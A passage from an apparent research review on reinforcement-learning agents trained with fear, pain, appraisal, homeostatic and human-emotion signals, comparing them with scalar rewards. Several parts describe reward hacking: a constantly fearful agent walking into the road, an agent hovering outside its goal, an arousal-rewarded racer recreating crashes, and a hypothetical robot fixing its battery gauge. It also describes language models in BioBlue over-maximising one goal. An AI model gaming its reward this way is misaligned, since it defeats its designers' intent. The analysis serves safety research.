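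An agent with intrinsic fear still maximises one number, so the method helps by adding a separate memory rather than by keeping several objectives apart. The researchers also tried replaying catastrophes to the DQN more often, but this did no better than the ordinary version. The agent seems to have needed a lasting record of the states that led up to the catastrophes, as well as memories of the catastrophes themselves.

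In the Atari games, only the fearful agent learned which events counted as catastrophes, so these experiments did not compare agents that had the same information. Lipton and colleagues also did not change a game after training to see whether the fear carried over.

### Expecting the worst about pain

In *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots*, Stefan Elfwing and Ben Seymour asked whether there is any computational reason to predict rewards and punishments separately, as the brain seems to do. Their algorithm, MaxPain, splits each reward into a positive part r⁺ and a negative part r⁻ and learns a value function for each:

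target for Q⁺ = r⁺ + γ max Q⁺(s′, a′)

target for Q⁻ = r⁻ + γ min Q⁻(s′, a′)

Punishments are negative, so taking the minimum selects the most painful next action. Suppose the tea robot is working near a staircase and the punishment for falling is −10. Ordinary Q-learning calculates values as if the agent will choose the best action from the next step on, so rolling along the edge carries no penalty. MaxPain's pain predictor calculates them as if the agent will choose the most painful one. With γ = 0.9, moving to the edge has a pain value of 0.9 × −10 = −9, and moving to a position one step further back has a value of −8.1. The agent then weighs these predictions against its reward predictions, and usually keeps some distance from the stairs.

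MaxPain nearly passes the same-information comparison by design, because r⁺ and r⁻ add up to the original reward. The split also lets the agent be optimistic about reward and pessimistic about pain, which it could not do if it had already added the two together.

Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, tested two methods derived from MaxPain on a simulated wheeled robot in three mazes. The robot earned 5 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.5 for each collision. A DQN, which uses scalar reward, took the longest routes and collided most. Soft Q-learning, also scalar, collided much less. In this test, it averaged over possible next actions instead of assuming the best one. The older of the two MaxPain-derived methods cut collisions quickly, though its collision rate varied a lot in the hardest maze. The newer one, in which the reward and pain systems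 influence each other's training, started more slowly but was steadier.

A scalar learner therefore achieved a good part of the safety just by being less optimistic. Wang and Uchibe also tuned the newest agent for this study but took the other agents' settings from earlier work, so some of the newest agent's advantage may come from tuning.

An agent that avoids pain collects few painful experiences to learn from. To correct this, *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) introduced separate replay buffers for reward and punishment. In Wang and Uchibe's simpler grid mazes, separate buffers sped up learning and reduced collisions. When they strongly coupled the reward and punishment systems, agents with a single buffer often reverted to risky shortcuts.

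None of these experiments tests reward hacking, because the reward already included the collisions that Wang and Uchibe counted. They also tested the robots in the same mazes used for training. MaxPain's advantage may not extend far beyond navigation, since MaxPain played games poorly when *A Story of Two Streams* (2019) used it as a baseline.

### Cars that brake early

Researchers at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) based a driving program, FNI-RL, on the amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to threats. Its fear signal combines expected harm with uncertainty. During training, a second agent tries to maximize this signal, while FNI-RL tries to make progress and keep its total fear below a limit. According to NTU (2024), FNI-RL had fewer collisions and traffic violations than other driving programs, and did better than human drivers when a car suddenly cut in.

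Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, compared FNI-RL with two standard scalar learners, SAC and TD3, and with their own system, SAGE. Their fear signal is

F = β × predicted harm + (1 − β) × uncertainty.

When the fear signal F rises above a threshold, an expert takes over the driving, and SAGE later imitates the expert's actions. The threshold is lower in unfamiliar surroundings. For example, with β = 0.5, a predicted harm of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.6 give F = 0.5. SAGE might keep driving on a familiar road with a threshold of 0.7, but hand over to the expert on an unfamiliar road with a threshold of 0.3.

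The table shows how often each learner crashed in 400 traffic scenes it had trained on and 100 it had not. In the hostile versions, other cars made moves such as cutting in sharply.

| Learner | Normal, trained | Normal, new | Hostile, trained | Hostile, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 18.9% | 21.2% | 39.2% | 43.8% |
| TD3 | 18.6% | 20.6% | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| FNI-RL | 9.8% | 12.4% | 24.7% | 29.0% |
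| SAGE | 4.8% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 13.2% |

Both driving agents with a fear signal crashed much less than those without one, and they kept most of this advantage in new scenes. But every agent's crash rate rose by two to five percentage points in new scenes, and in normal traffic the rise was no smaller for the agents with a fear signal, so the signal did not clearly help their caution generalise. The new scenes came from the same collection as the old ones, which makes this a mild test of value generalisation.

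In a harder test, the cars switched to a second route after 1,000 episodes on the first. FNI-RL's performance fell along with the ordinary learner's, while SAGE's fell less and recovered sooner. However, only SAGE had help from an expert that had already trained on the second route.

The scalar reward in the traffic scenes was also a weak baseline. It deducted 10 points for leaving the road but only 1 for a collision, the same amount a car earned for one unit of forward progress. SAGE had a separate safety cost that treated both as violations, and it gave any violation a value too low for later rewards to offset. A scalar learner with a larger collision penalty might have narrowed the gap with SAGE.

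Hu and colleagues' tests on a real wheeled robot suggest how much the expert contributed. In four obstacle courses with 20 attempts each, SAGE succeeded all 80 times and SAC 47 times. HG-DAgger, which learns from expert corrections but has no fear signal, succeeded 70 times. The fear signal may still have been useful for deciding when to call the expert, but it can't account for the whole difference between 47 and 80.

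*Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) criticises FNI-RL for basing fear only on the current state. Two junctions can look similar even though a neighbouring car is about to turn at one and go straight at the other. Brain-SAD predicts how the cars will move next and bases its fear on that prediction. Mild fear adjusts its normal driving, and strong fear switches it to an emergency policy. Rong and colleagues report more successful trips and steadier behaviour across a series of junctions. Basing fear on predictions is closer to Skalse and Abate's modal tasks, which depend on what could happen as well as what does.

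None of this work tests whether a car can lower its fear signal without driving more safely. If the signal measures uncertainty, for instance, a car could lower it by keeping to roads it already knows, even if they are more dangerous. Hu and colleagues do warn that SAGE's fear signal may be wrong when its sensors fail or a situation is very unusual.

### Too much fear

A fearful agent can avoid so much that it no longer does its job. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that has to reach a goal along a pavement. Stepping into the road ends the episode without any penalty, so the ordinary reward contains no information about the danger.

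The researchers gave the agent a memory network trained on 38 short sequences of approaching the road and 38 of moving elsewhere. The network compares the agent's last three views with these examples. If the estimated probability that the agent is heading for danger exceeds a threshold, the agent loses points.

An agent without fear survived for an average of 115 steps out of a possible 150, while fearful agents with thresholds of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.95 survived for 129, 135 and 108. Sanchez and colleagues compare the lowest threshold to generalised anxiety disorder, in which people treat harmless details as signs of danger. The low-threshold agent does react to weak resemblances, and they describe its behaviour as extremely risk-averse. The agent with the middle threshold survived longest, but the low-threshold agent found the goal more consistently, which is surprising given the comparison.

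More importantly, these agents survived but earned almost no task reward, averaging at most 0.001 compared with 0.769 for a method that started from a known good policy. An agent that only turned on the spot would last all 150 steps and never reach the goal. The comparison with the fearless agent also fails the same-information test, because only the fearful agents had seen examples of the danger.

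In *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the fear signal had no threshold and penalized the agent slightly at every step. Agents with this constant fear lasted only 44 steps, against 117 for agents with none. They lost about 22 points per episode, or half a point per step. At that rate they would have lost about 58 points by surviving for 117 steps, so they lost fewer points by walking into the road. This is a clear case of reward hacking through a fear signal, since the agents reduced their total fear penalty by doing what the signal was supposed to make them avoid.

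In the same study, a threshold of 0.60 again worked best, at 142 steps, while 0.25 was not significantly better than no fear. Sanchez and colleagues now attribute the weak result at 0.25 to the signal switching on too rarely, but this is hard to reconcile with their formula, in which lowering the threshold can only make the same network react more often. For now, the link between low thresholds and anxiety is best treated as an analogy.

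They also tried a racing game in which touching the grass ended the run. Training the agent to fear the edge of the track at a threshold of 0.60 cut its survival from 33 steps to 18. Rewarding it for resembling examples of driving in the middle raised survival to 88 steps at the best setting. However, that agent scored only 1.4 points from the game itself, compared with 4.7 for the ordinary agent.

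Another weakness is that the agent can't unlearn a fear. Lipton and colleagues' agents benefited from never forgetting danger, but a permanent memory is a drawback once the danger is gone. If the tea robot's owner puts a gate across the stairs, the robot should start using the landing again.

*Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025) describes a trade-off between safety and efficiency in agents that combine several value functions. One source of caution is Pavlovian fear, an automatic tendency to withdraw from predicted harm whether or not withdrawing helps. It protects an inexperienced agent, but an agent that always withdraws never discovers that a place has become safe. In simulations with Seymour and others, Mahajan let fear influence choices strongly while outcomes were uncertain and less as they became predictable. This kept early exploration safe without making the agent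 permanently timid. *"Feariosity"-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation* (Hu, Mo and colleagues) likewise balances fear against curiosity in a robot that must navigate.

### The missing disgust agent

No published agent appears to have been trained with a signal that works like disgust. The closest work is a theory from Wang (2025), who does not train an agent but suggests in *Functionalist Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning* that disgust at bad behaviour grows out of an inborn dislike of certain smells, which learning extends to people and ideas. Psychologists study how people learn disgust, as in *Pupillary reactions depend on disgust sensitivity in conceptual pavlovian disgust conditioning* (2025), and rats' taste aversions show how nausea can teach avoidance, but neither line of research provides a design for a machine.

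A disgust signal could spread by contact, unlike the fear signals above. In a well-known experiment from the 1980s, the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues dipped a dead, sterilised cockroach into a glass of juice, and people no longer wanted to drink the juice even though it looked the same as before. The robot's fear of the stairs fades as it moves away from them, but a contaminated mug would stay disgusting wherever it was moved.

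A designer could give each object a contamination mark between 0 and 1 and pass on 80% of it at every contact. A filthy cloth marked 1 would give a mug 0.8, and the mug would give a clean tray 0.64. Washing would reset the mark to 0. Taint tracking, a similar technique in computer security, marks data from an untrusted source and anything a program computes from it.

The robot needs this mark because a camera can't show where a mug has been. But once the state includes the mark, a scalar reward can depend on it just as well as a separate disgust channel could. Contact spread is therefore a reason to give the robot better memory, and a comparison based on equal information would give both learners the mark.

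Disgust can also resist trade-offs. Few people would drink from a dirty mug just because the tea arrived early, and adding more clean tea doesn't help. The owner gave the same single mark to the fast trip with the used mug and the slow, safe trip, but a disgust signal with a veto would reject the fast one. Wang's theory would not give this result by default, because in it pleasant and unpleasant feelings can usually cancel out.

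Such a signal could easily go wrong in the ways fear does. If marks spread at full strength and washing did not clear them, the robot would eventually avoid touching anything in the kitchen. If a second under the tap cleared a mark, the robot could learn to splash every mug and serve it dirty. A useful first experiment would train robots on mugs, then test whether they also keep a knife used on raw chicken away from the salad.

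## Trained agents with appraisals and bodily needs

Researchers have trained agents on appraisals and bodily needs, usually to make them learn faster. A designer can compute an appraisal such as novelty for almost any task, whereas fear and disgust respond to particular kinds of harm. Bodily needs apply to fewer tasks than appraisals do, but unlike most rewards, they have a limit, since an agent that has eaten enough gains nothing from eating more.

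### Appraisals as formulas

A reinforcement learner can keep records of where it has been, what it expected and what happened, and designers can turn these records into appraisals. Moerland and colleagues collected the formulas in their survey of 52 papers. In two of the simplest, d is the agent's estimated distance from its goal and c is the number of steps since it last visited its current position:

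relevance = 1 / (1 + d)

recency = 1 − 1/c

A tea robot's relevance is 0.2 when it is four steps from the living room and 0.5 when it is one step away. Recency, despite its name, is higher for places the robot has not visited lately. It is 0 for a spot last visited one step ago and 0.9 for one last visited ten steps ago. A common design multiplies each appraisal by a weight and adds the results to the ordinary reward, so the learner still receives one number.

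Researchers don't agree on how to translate the psychological terms into formulas. In the papers that Moerland and colleagues surveyed, "control" could mean that the agent had visited a state often, that no obstacles stood in its way, or that it had succeeded more often than it had failed. By the first definition, the tea robot would have plenty of control at the top of a staircase it has visited often, even though one wrong move could make it fall. An experiment on "control" therefore tests one formula, and a different formula might give a different result.

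Adding appraisals to the reward can also give the agent a new way to game it. Suppose delivering the tea earns 1 point and ends the trip, and the designer adds half the relevance at every step. Arriving (d = 0) earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Waiting one step short of the goal earns 0.25 per step, which with γ = 0.9 is worth 2.5 in total, so the robot does best by stopping outside the living-room door. Marklund and colleagues' agent stayed on its stepping stone for the same reason. Rewarding only changes in relevance would solve this, but Moerland and colleagues observe that appraisal rewards usually don't subtract the previous value.

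### What the 52 papers measured

Moerland and colleagues sorted the papers' results into categories, none of which covered reward hacking or values in new situations. The closest evidence is that at least four teams reported fewer accidents or harmful encounters. For example, Sandra Gadanho and John Hallam gave a simulated robot drives such as hunger, pain and restlessness, derived emotions from them, and rewarded the robot for positive emotions. It collided less than a robot without emotions and earned more reward on average. Another team's emotional robot also collided less, but took longer to reach its destination.

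As in Wang and Uchibe's mazes, the reward for Gadanho and Hallam's robot already accounted for collisions, in this case through the robot's pain, so the result does not test reward hacking. The rest of the evidence is hard to compare because most teams built their own small test environments, and Moerland and colleagues found no team that had repeated another's test. In several papers, the emotions had no effect on what the agent learned or did.

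Some more recent work still models emotions without using them to train an agent. In *Simulating Emotions With an Integrated Computational Model of Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Jiayi Eurus Zhang and colleagues used a reinforcement learner to model a person doing a task on a computer. They computed appraisals from the learner's value predictions, then used them to predict when people would feel happy, bored or irritated. The emotions did not change the learner's reward.

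### Searching for the right weights

In 2011, Pedro Sequeira, Francisco Melo and Ana Paiva developed one of the clearest appraisal-based rewards. Their agents foraged in small simulated worlds, some with enemies, and received extra reward for four appraisals.

| Appraisal | High when |
|---|---|
| Novelty | The agent has rarely visited the state |
| Control | The agent has often visited the state |
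| Goal relevance | The goal seems close |
| Valence | The current reward is large compared with the state's learned value |

The researchers searched for the combination of weights that gave the agent the highest fitness, a separate measure of how well it had done at the task, rather than choosing the weights by hand. They compared this process to evolution. In Moerland and colleagues' summary, the agents with appraisals achieved higher average fitness than those without.

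The agents could do better on fitness when rewarded for something else because they had limited senses and limited time to learn. For example, an agent that finds a little food near its starting point may never discover a better supply behind a fence, but a novelty bonus gives it a reason to look.

The search also protects against some reward hacking. If a weight on goal relevance makes the agent hover beside its food, its fitness is low and the search rejects that weight. This protection requires a correct measure of fitness, which is much easier to find for foraging in a simulated world than for helpfulness. Sequeira and colleagues also tuned the weights for each environment, so their results do not show that the same weights would work in a new one.

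The four appraisals are also less varied than they seem. Novelty falls and control rises with the number of visits, so rewarding control is close to penalising novelty. Goal relevance is a more serious problem because it gave the agents an estimate of their distance from the goal, which Moerland and colleagues point out the agents without appraisals did not have.

The same objection applies to Robert Marinier and John Laird's 2008 experiment, which trained an agent to find its way through a maze. The agent's reward combined appraisals such as suddenness, pleasantness, relevance, control and power, and the agent learned the maze in fewer attempts than an ordinary learner. But it could sense roughly whether it was getting closer to the exit, and that alone could explain the faster learning.

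Designers can also let a search process choose the signals. In later work, Sequeira and colleagues used genetic programming, which breeds and mutates formulas, to find useful appraisals instead of specifying them. Williams and colleagues trained a robot's navigation system with two internal units that could respond to pain, novelty, progress and control. One unit came to respond to progress and control and made the robot drive faster. The other came to respond to pain and novelty and made it slow down. The researchers named the units "happy" and "fear" only after seeing what they had learned. This is closer to Barrett's view of emotion than to Panksepp's, since the categories came from learning. Moerland and colleagues predict that learned signals will transfer better between tasks, but the robot's results concerned collisions and routes, not transfer.

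### A reward that runs out

Appraisal rewards usually have no point at which the agent has had enough. Bodily needs do, and Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this property into a general formula for reward. Each need i has a level hᵢ and a set point hᵢ*, the level at which the body works best. The drive D measures how far all the needs are from their set points:

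D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = D before the step − D after the step

The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive rises. With n = 4 and m = 2, a single need that is x units from its set point produces a drive of x². In the table, an animal is three units short of food and has no other needs, so its drive is 9.

| Unit of food | Food level afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
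| First | 2 short | 4 | 5 |
| Second | 1 short | 1 | 3 |
| Third | At the set point | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | 1 over | 1 | −1 |
| Fifth | 2 over | 4 | −3 |

The food is the same each time, but its reward shrinks as the animal fills up and then becomes a punishment.

Suppose the animal is three units short of food and one unit short of water. Its drive is √(3⁴ + 1⁴), or about 9.06. A unit of food lowers the drive to √(2⁴ + 1⁴), or about 4.12, for a reward of 4.93. A unit of water lowers it only to 9, for a reward of 0.06. With this single reward, meeting the more urgent need is more rewarding, so the animal doesn't need a separate rule for priorities. Being very thirsty also makes eating less rewarding, an effect that Yoshida and colleagues say appears in animal behaviour too. If the animal were three units short of both, the first unit of food would give a reward of 2.88, compared with 5 if it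 were short only of food.

An agent cannot profit by making itself hungry in order to enjoy a meal. Letting the drive rise from 0 to 1 costs a point, and bringing it back down earns a point later, when discounting has made it worth less. Relief points for the tea robot lacked this protection. Keramati and Gutkin proved the general result, which one can write as

total discounted reward = D at the start − (1 − γ) × (discounted total of all later drives)

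The starting drive is fixed, so an animal can earn more reward only by keeping later drives low. The proof requires discounting, because if γ were 1, the last term would disappear, and an animal that went hungry all day and ate at night would earn as much as one that ate in the morning.

The original theory also assumed that the body stays the same when the agent does nothing, so an agent could reach its set points once and then stop. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, added needs that change continuously and fatigue that forces the agent to rest. Their simulated agent learned how its body worked and how to keep itself in good condition.

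A limit on each need removes one cause of reward hacking, the incentive to keep accumulating whatever earns points. But the formula limits only the food in an animal's stomach, not the food it stores, so an agent that expects shortages could still hoard. The formula also relies on sensors to measure the body. A robot that could fix its battery gauge at the set point would have no drive from that need, even as the battery ran flat. Laurencon and colleagues mention that researchers have used the theory to model cocaine addiction, which gives little reason to think a homeostatic agent resists bad rewards.

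The formula leaves open whether a learner does better with its single number or with a separate reward for each need.

### One learner for each need

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested agents in a grid world with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Each agent had four internal levels, which started at 0.5, had set points of 5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. Moving to a place rich in a resource raised the matching level. Staying there kept that need satisfied while the other three levels fell.

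One agent was a single deep Q-network that learned from Keramati and Gutkin's combined reward. The other had four smaller networks, each with a reward based on one need. At every step, each of the four networks predicted the value of moving in each direction, and the agent normally chose the direction with the highest total.

This is close to a comparison in which both agents have the same information. Every network received the same nearby squares and all four internal levels as input, and both agents had about 1.09 million parameters. The researchers tuned the discount factor for the single network and reused it for the four smaller ones, which if anything favoured the single network.

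Q-learners normally start by choosing actions at random and gradually rely more on what they have learned. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this period from 1 step to 10,000. The single network did better with more random exploration, while the agent with four networks did about equally well whatever the length. With only one step, it matched or beat the best single networks. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also provides exploration for the others. When hunger drives the agent towards food, for instance, the network for thirst receives data from new parts of the grid and may learn where the water is.

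The agent with four networks also learned faster. In runs where exploration declined over 5,000 steps, it reached stable levels sooner than the single-network agent, which overshot its set points.

Halfway through the 30,000 steps, the researchers fixed the fourth internal level at 20, far above anything either agent had experienced. Neither agent could then change that level, but both could still regulate the other three. The agent with four networks did so, while the agent with a single network let them drift and did not clearly recover. The researchers repeated this test with 50 agents of each type.

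This is weaker evidence for separate rewards than it seems, because the two agents' rewards differed in size as well as arrangement. If all four needs are one unit from their set points, correcting one of them lowers the combined drive from √4 to √3 and gives the single network a reward of 0.27. Once the fourth level is stuck at 20, it is 15 units too high and contributes 15⁴ = 50,625 to the sum inside the square root. Correcting one of the other needs then gives a reward of about 0.002. In the agent with separate rewards, the network for that need receives 1 in both cases.

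The best levels for the three remaining needs have not changed, but the single network must now learn from differences in reward over 100 times smaller than before, and its prediction errors may be larger than those differences. A simple remedy would be to train it on the sum of the four separate rewards. That scalar would also give a reward of 1 for correcting the need, however far off the fourth level was. The 2022 experiment did not include a network trained this way, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from using four networks and how much from a better formula.

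The formula probably explains less of the result on exploration. At the start, when all four needs are equally far from their set points, the combined reward for a small improvement in one need is half the separate reward. This difference matters much less than a factor of several hundred.

The number of networks may also matter, regardless of the rewards. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* compared modular and undivided agents on a navigation task with no separate needs. The modular agents generalised better to altered versions of the task, even after the undivided ones had ten times their usual training. To isolate the effect of separate rewards, researchers would need to compare two agents with equally modular networks, one trained on separate rewards and the other on their total.

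Separate learners have their own weakness, because adding up their predictions can make an agent wait forever. Suppose a robot is in a hallway with three doors, and behind each door, one step away, is a job worth 1 point. Each job has its own Q-learner, which predicts value as if the robot will do whatever is best for that job from the next step on. The robot picks the action with the highest total across the learners. With γ = 0.9, entering a room is worth 1 to that room's learner and 0.81 to each of the other two, whose jobs the robot could reach two steps later, for a total of 2.62. Waiting in the hallway is worth 0.9 to each learner, for a total of 2.7. The robot therefore waits, and since the totals are the same at every later step, it never enters a room.

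Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars identified the underlying problem in 2003. They proved that summing the predictions leads to the best overall behaviour if each learner bases its predictions on what the whole agent actually does next. Byrnes's separate value predictions work this way, so they add up to the ordinary total. Dulberg and colleagues used the version without that guarantee. It worked well in their grid world, perhaps because waiting there makes every need more urgent.

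The group reported a wider set of simulations in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). The agents with a learner for each need again explored without outside help and coped better when the environment changed. They also kept their needs in balance as the number of needs grew, which is encouraging for designers who want more than the two to four objectives most multi-objective methods handle. After further analysis, the group attributed these advantages to exploration and more efficient internal representations.

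If these results hold up against a better scalar formula, they are evidence that separate rewards help values generalise, because the agent kept meeting its remaining needs in a situation it had not trained for. They are not evidence about reward hacking, because the researchers scored the same internal levels that the agents optimised, so no agent could raise its reward through a false reading.

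### Tests of knowing when to stop

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2024), by Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö, describes small grid worlds for testing agents that should have balanced and limited goals. In some, an agent has to eat and drink without overdoing either, leave enough food to grow back, or share food with another agent. In others, it collects gold and silver, which have diminishing returns, so it should gather some of both. An agent that maximised one quantity would fail most of these tests.

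*BioBlue* (2025), by Pihlakas and colleagues, turned several of these situations into text and gave them to two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The models had to choose how much to consume or collect at each of many steps. They often began sensibly, then took more and more of one thing, ignoring its target and their other goals. A model that started doing this usually did not recover. In some runs, the models kept everything in balance until the end.

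The early success shows that the models could understand the instructions. Pihlakas and colleagues interpret the later failures as a tendency to maximise a single unlimited goal. A less dramatic explanation is that language models tend to continue patterns in their own earlier output, so a few large numbers in a row can lead to larger ones. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

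*BioBlue* also does not compare ways of training, since the researchers described the goals to finished models and did not train them on separate rewards. Both models were small ones from 2024 that much stronger models have since replaced. *BioBlue* is still useful because its tests are long. A model that balanced two needs correctly for ten steps would pass a short test, even if it stopped doing so later.

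### Excitement on the racetrack

Go-Blend is a method for training game-playing agents with records of how excited human players felt. Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues tried it on a simple arcade game, then applied it to a racing game in *Play with Emotion* (2022). They had records of 108 games in which the players had rated their own arousal from moment to moment. The 27 expert players they picked from these records had all earned the maximum score of 16.

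The method keeps an archive of game situations. It repeatedly returns to one of them, tries 25 actions, and saves any new situation or better way of reaching an old one. It estimates how exciting a situation is by averaging the arousal ratings from the five most similar moments in the human records. The table gives the average final score from three runs of each design.

| What the agent received reward for | How it chose where to explore from | Final score |
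|---|---|---|
| Game score | At random | 12.33 |
| High arousal | At random | 3.00 |
| Matching the experts' average arousal | At random | 11.00 |
| Game score | More often where arousal matched the experts' | 13.33 |

The agent rewarded for high arousal drove erratically and spent 60% of its time off the road. In the illustrated run, it did not finish the first lap. The researchers suspect that players had rated their own mistakes as highly arousing, so the agent earned reward by recreating them. If the aim is good driving, this is reward hacking. It shows the danger of maximising an emotional dimension that has no fixed connection with success, since a driver can be excited both when the race is going well and when the car is about to hit a wall.

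Matching the experts' arousal worked much better. To match it throughout the race, the agent had to be excited at the same times as the experts, for example when driving round a vertical loop. The arousal record therefore partly showed when the agent should reach each part of the track in a good race. An agent rewarded instead for staying within a narrow range around the experts' arousal spent more of the race in that range, but scored only 8.00 because it drove slowly.

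The highest score came from the design that used arousal only to guide exploration and kept the game score as the reward. The advantage was small, one point with a margin of error of about half a point on each average. The agents also didn't have the same information, since the one that explored at random had no access to the experts' arousal ratings. In separate experiments, imitating the arousal of weaker players did not produce competent drivers, which suggests that the experts' ratings helped because they contained information about expert driving.

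## Human emotional reactions as a training signal

The Go-Blend experiments used players' ratings of their own excitement. People also react without being asked, and a machine that could read those reactions would get feedback without any extra effort from them. The tea robot's owner may not want to fill in four readings after every trip, but would still wince when the robot nearly scalds someone.

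### From a wince to a training update

Suppose a visitor winces as the robot swings round the corner. Learning from the wince takes four steps:

1. Sensing: a camera, microphone or pulse sensor records the reaction.
2. Decoding: a program turns the recording into numbers, such as 0.8 for fear and 0.1 for amusement.
3. Assignment: the program works out which action the person was reacting to. If the wince comes a second late, the robot may already be putting the mug down, and a careless program would punish it for that.
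4. Training: the numbers change the robot's policy, usually after a formula has combined them into one reward.

### A driver's pulse

When people are frightened, their bodies divert blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, so the pulse in a fingertip gets weaker. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, used this to train a simulated car. Four experienced drivers each spent about 20 minutes steering through a virtual maze with a sensor on one finger. A neural network then learned to predict the strength of the pulse from the driver's view, on a scale where low numbers meant more stress. After that the car needed no human driver, because the network supplied the reaction:

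reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse

A lower λ makes the car more cautious.

McDuff and Kapoor tested cars on three tasks: maintaining speed, travelling far and reaching a goal. In all three, a car trained on a suitable mixture of rewards learned faster than an ordinary DQN and became cautious about collisions sooner. A car trained on the pulse alone stayed safe by hardly moving, much like the overly fearful agents in other experiments.

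McDuff and Kapoor also tested whether the network had learned more than to stay away from walls. In the speed task, they replaced the predicted pulse with a formula based on the exact distance to the wall, and the car did worse. This is a better baseline than most studies of artificial emotion provide. They think the pulse also reflected dangers such as turning sharply at speed, but a formula that included speed and steering might have done as well. The reported results used the network trained on one driver, the hardest of the four to predict, though the other networks gave similar results. The ordinary reward already deducted 10 points for a crash, so the experiment did not test reward hacking.

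### Reading faces

Facial expressions can convey more than a pulse, but they are harder to interpret. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers were not asked to teach the taxi, but their pay depended on its score, so they had a reason to care how it did.

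The six researchers first tried to interpret the facial reactions themselves. They watched the recordings alongside a version of the game that disguised the objects, then guessed how the three objects ranked in value. They scored each guess from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the correct order, with random guessing averaging 0. The researchers averaged 0.21. The best scored 0.57, and one did worse than chance.

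A neural network then learned to predict the reward from facial movements and nods or shakes of the head. Its input covered video from before and after each event, to allow for late reactions. Its predictions were better than random guessing on new recordings of the same people. In a live test with ten new people, the taxi used their reactions to update its estimates of which objects were valuable. It earned more than a randomly acting taxi in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it ended up favouring a ranking of the objects that led to the best behaviour.

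Fourteen of the original viewers also watched a robot arm that was supposed to put only cans in a recycling bin. When Cui and colleagues pooled the viewers' reactions, the network's ranking of eight attempts scored 0.70 on the same scale. The network's ability to read approval therefore carried over from taxis to recycling. But the arm only followed preset movements, so this tested how well the network read reactions, not values that a robot had learned. The study also compared the network with random guessing, which doesn't show how faces compare with simpler feedback, such as pressing a button.

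Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, used people's facial expressions to improve a program that draws simple sketches. In a pilot study with seven people, amusement and contentment were associated with high ratings for a sketch, and sadness and concentration with low ones. The researchers then recorded 28 people's facial reactions to 334 sketches through their webcams. They trained a network to predict these reactions and used it to steer the program towards sketches people were likely to enjoy.

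In a blind test with 76 people, the new sketches produced significantly more amusement and less sadness than the old ones. Contentment and concentration also moved in the right direction, but not significantly. In a second test, 79 people compared pairs of sketches and preferred the new version 2,843 times and the old one 1,770 times. The second test matters more because it measures preference separately from smiling. If the program had only learned to make people smile at bad drawings, people would have had no reason to prefer the new sketches.

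The old version had received no human feedback, so ordinary ratings might have improved the sketches just as much. The program may also have found a shortcut, as it seemed to learn that people smile more at cats with big, smiling faces. Drawing such faces is fine for a cartoon but less suitable when someone has asked for an angry cat.

### One rating for a whole conversation

In conversation, assignment becomes harder. Someone who enjoyed a half-hour chat can easily give it a good rating, but a developer needs to know which of a hundred or more remarks deserve the credit. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Global Reward to Local Rewards*, divided up the rating with the help of the listener's face. Their method, GELI, trains a reward model to score each remark while keeping two errors small:

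- the squared gap between the overall rating and the sum of the scores
- the squared gap between each remark's score and the listener's face, which counts as 1 if positive and 0 otherwise

Suppose a conversation of three remarks gets a rating of 4, and the listener smiles only after the second. Many sets of scores for the individual remarks add up to 4, but 1, 2 and 1 best match the listener's reactions. The finished reward model reads only text, so it can train a chatbot without a camera.

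Lee and colleagues trained the reward model on recorded video calls that averaged 31 minutes, then used it to train Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Crowd workers read replies from several versions of the model and picked the ones that met each criterion. The table gives the percentage of replies they picked for three of the eight criteria.

| Training signal | Emotional connection | Positivity | Would use again |
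|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 2) | 31 | 27 | 28 |
| Overall rating only | 21 | 16 | 11 |
| Faces only | 23 | 25 | 26 |
| Both | 40 | 44 | 42 |

Using either signal alone made the chatbot worse on these criteria, while using both made it clearly better. The overall rating may have provided too little information about individual remarks, and a smile too little about the conversation as a whole. The combined version also did better than the original on a second collection of dialogues, though by a smaller margin.

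This is some of the best evidence for combining emotional signals, but it is weaker evidence for keeping them separate, because the chatbot trained on a single score for each remark. The combined reward model also had more information than either of the two models it was compared with. Lee and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

### Simulated feelings

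Recording real people is slow, so some developers have a second language model play the user and report how that user would feel. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave each simulated user a personality, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After every reply from the chatbot, the simulator reasoned about how the user would feel and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. The final score, divided by 100, was the chatbot's reward.

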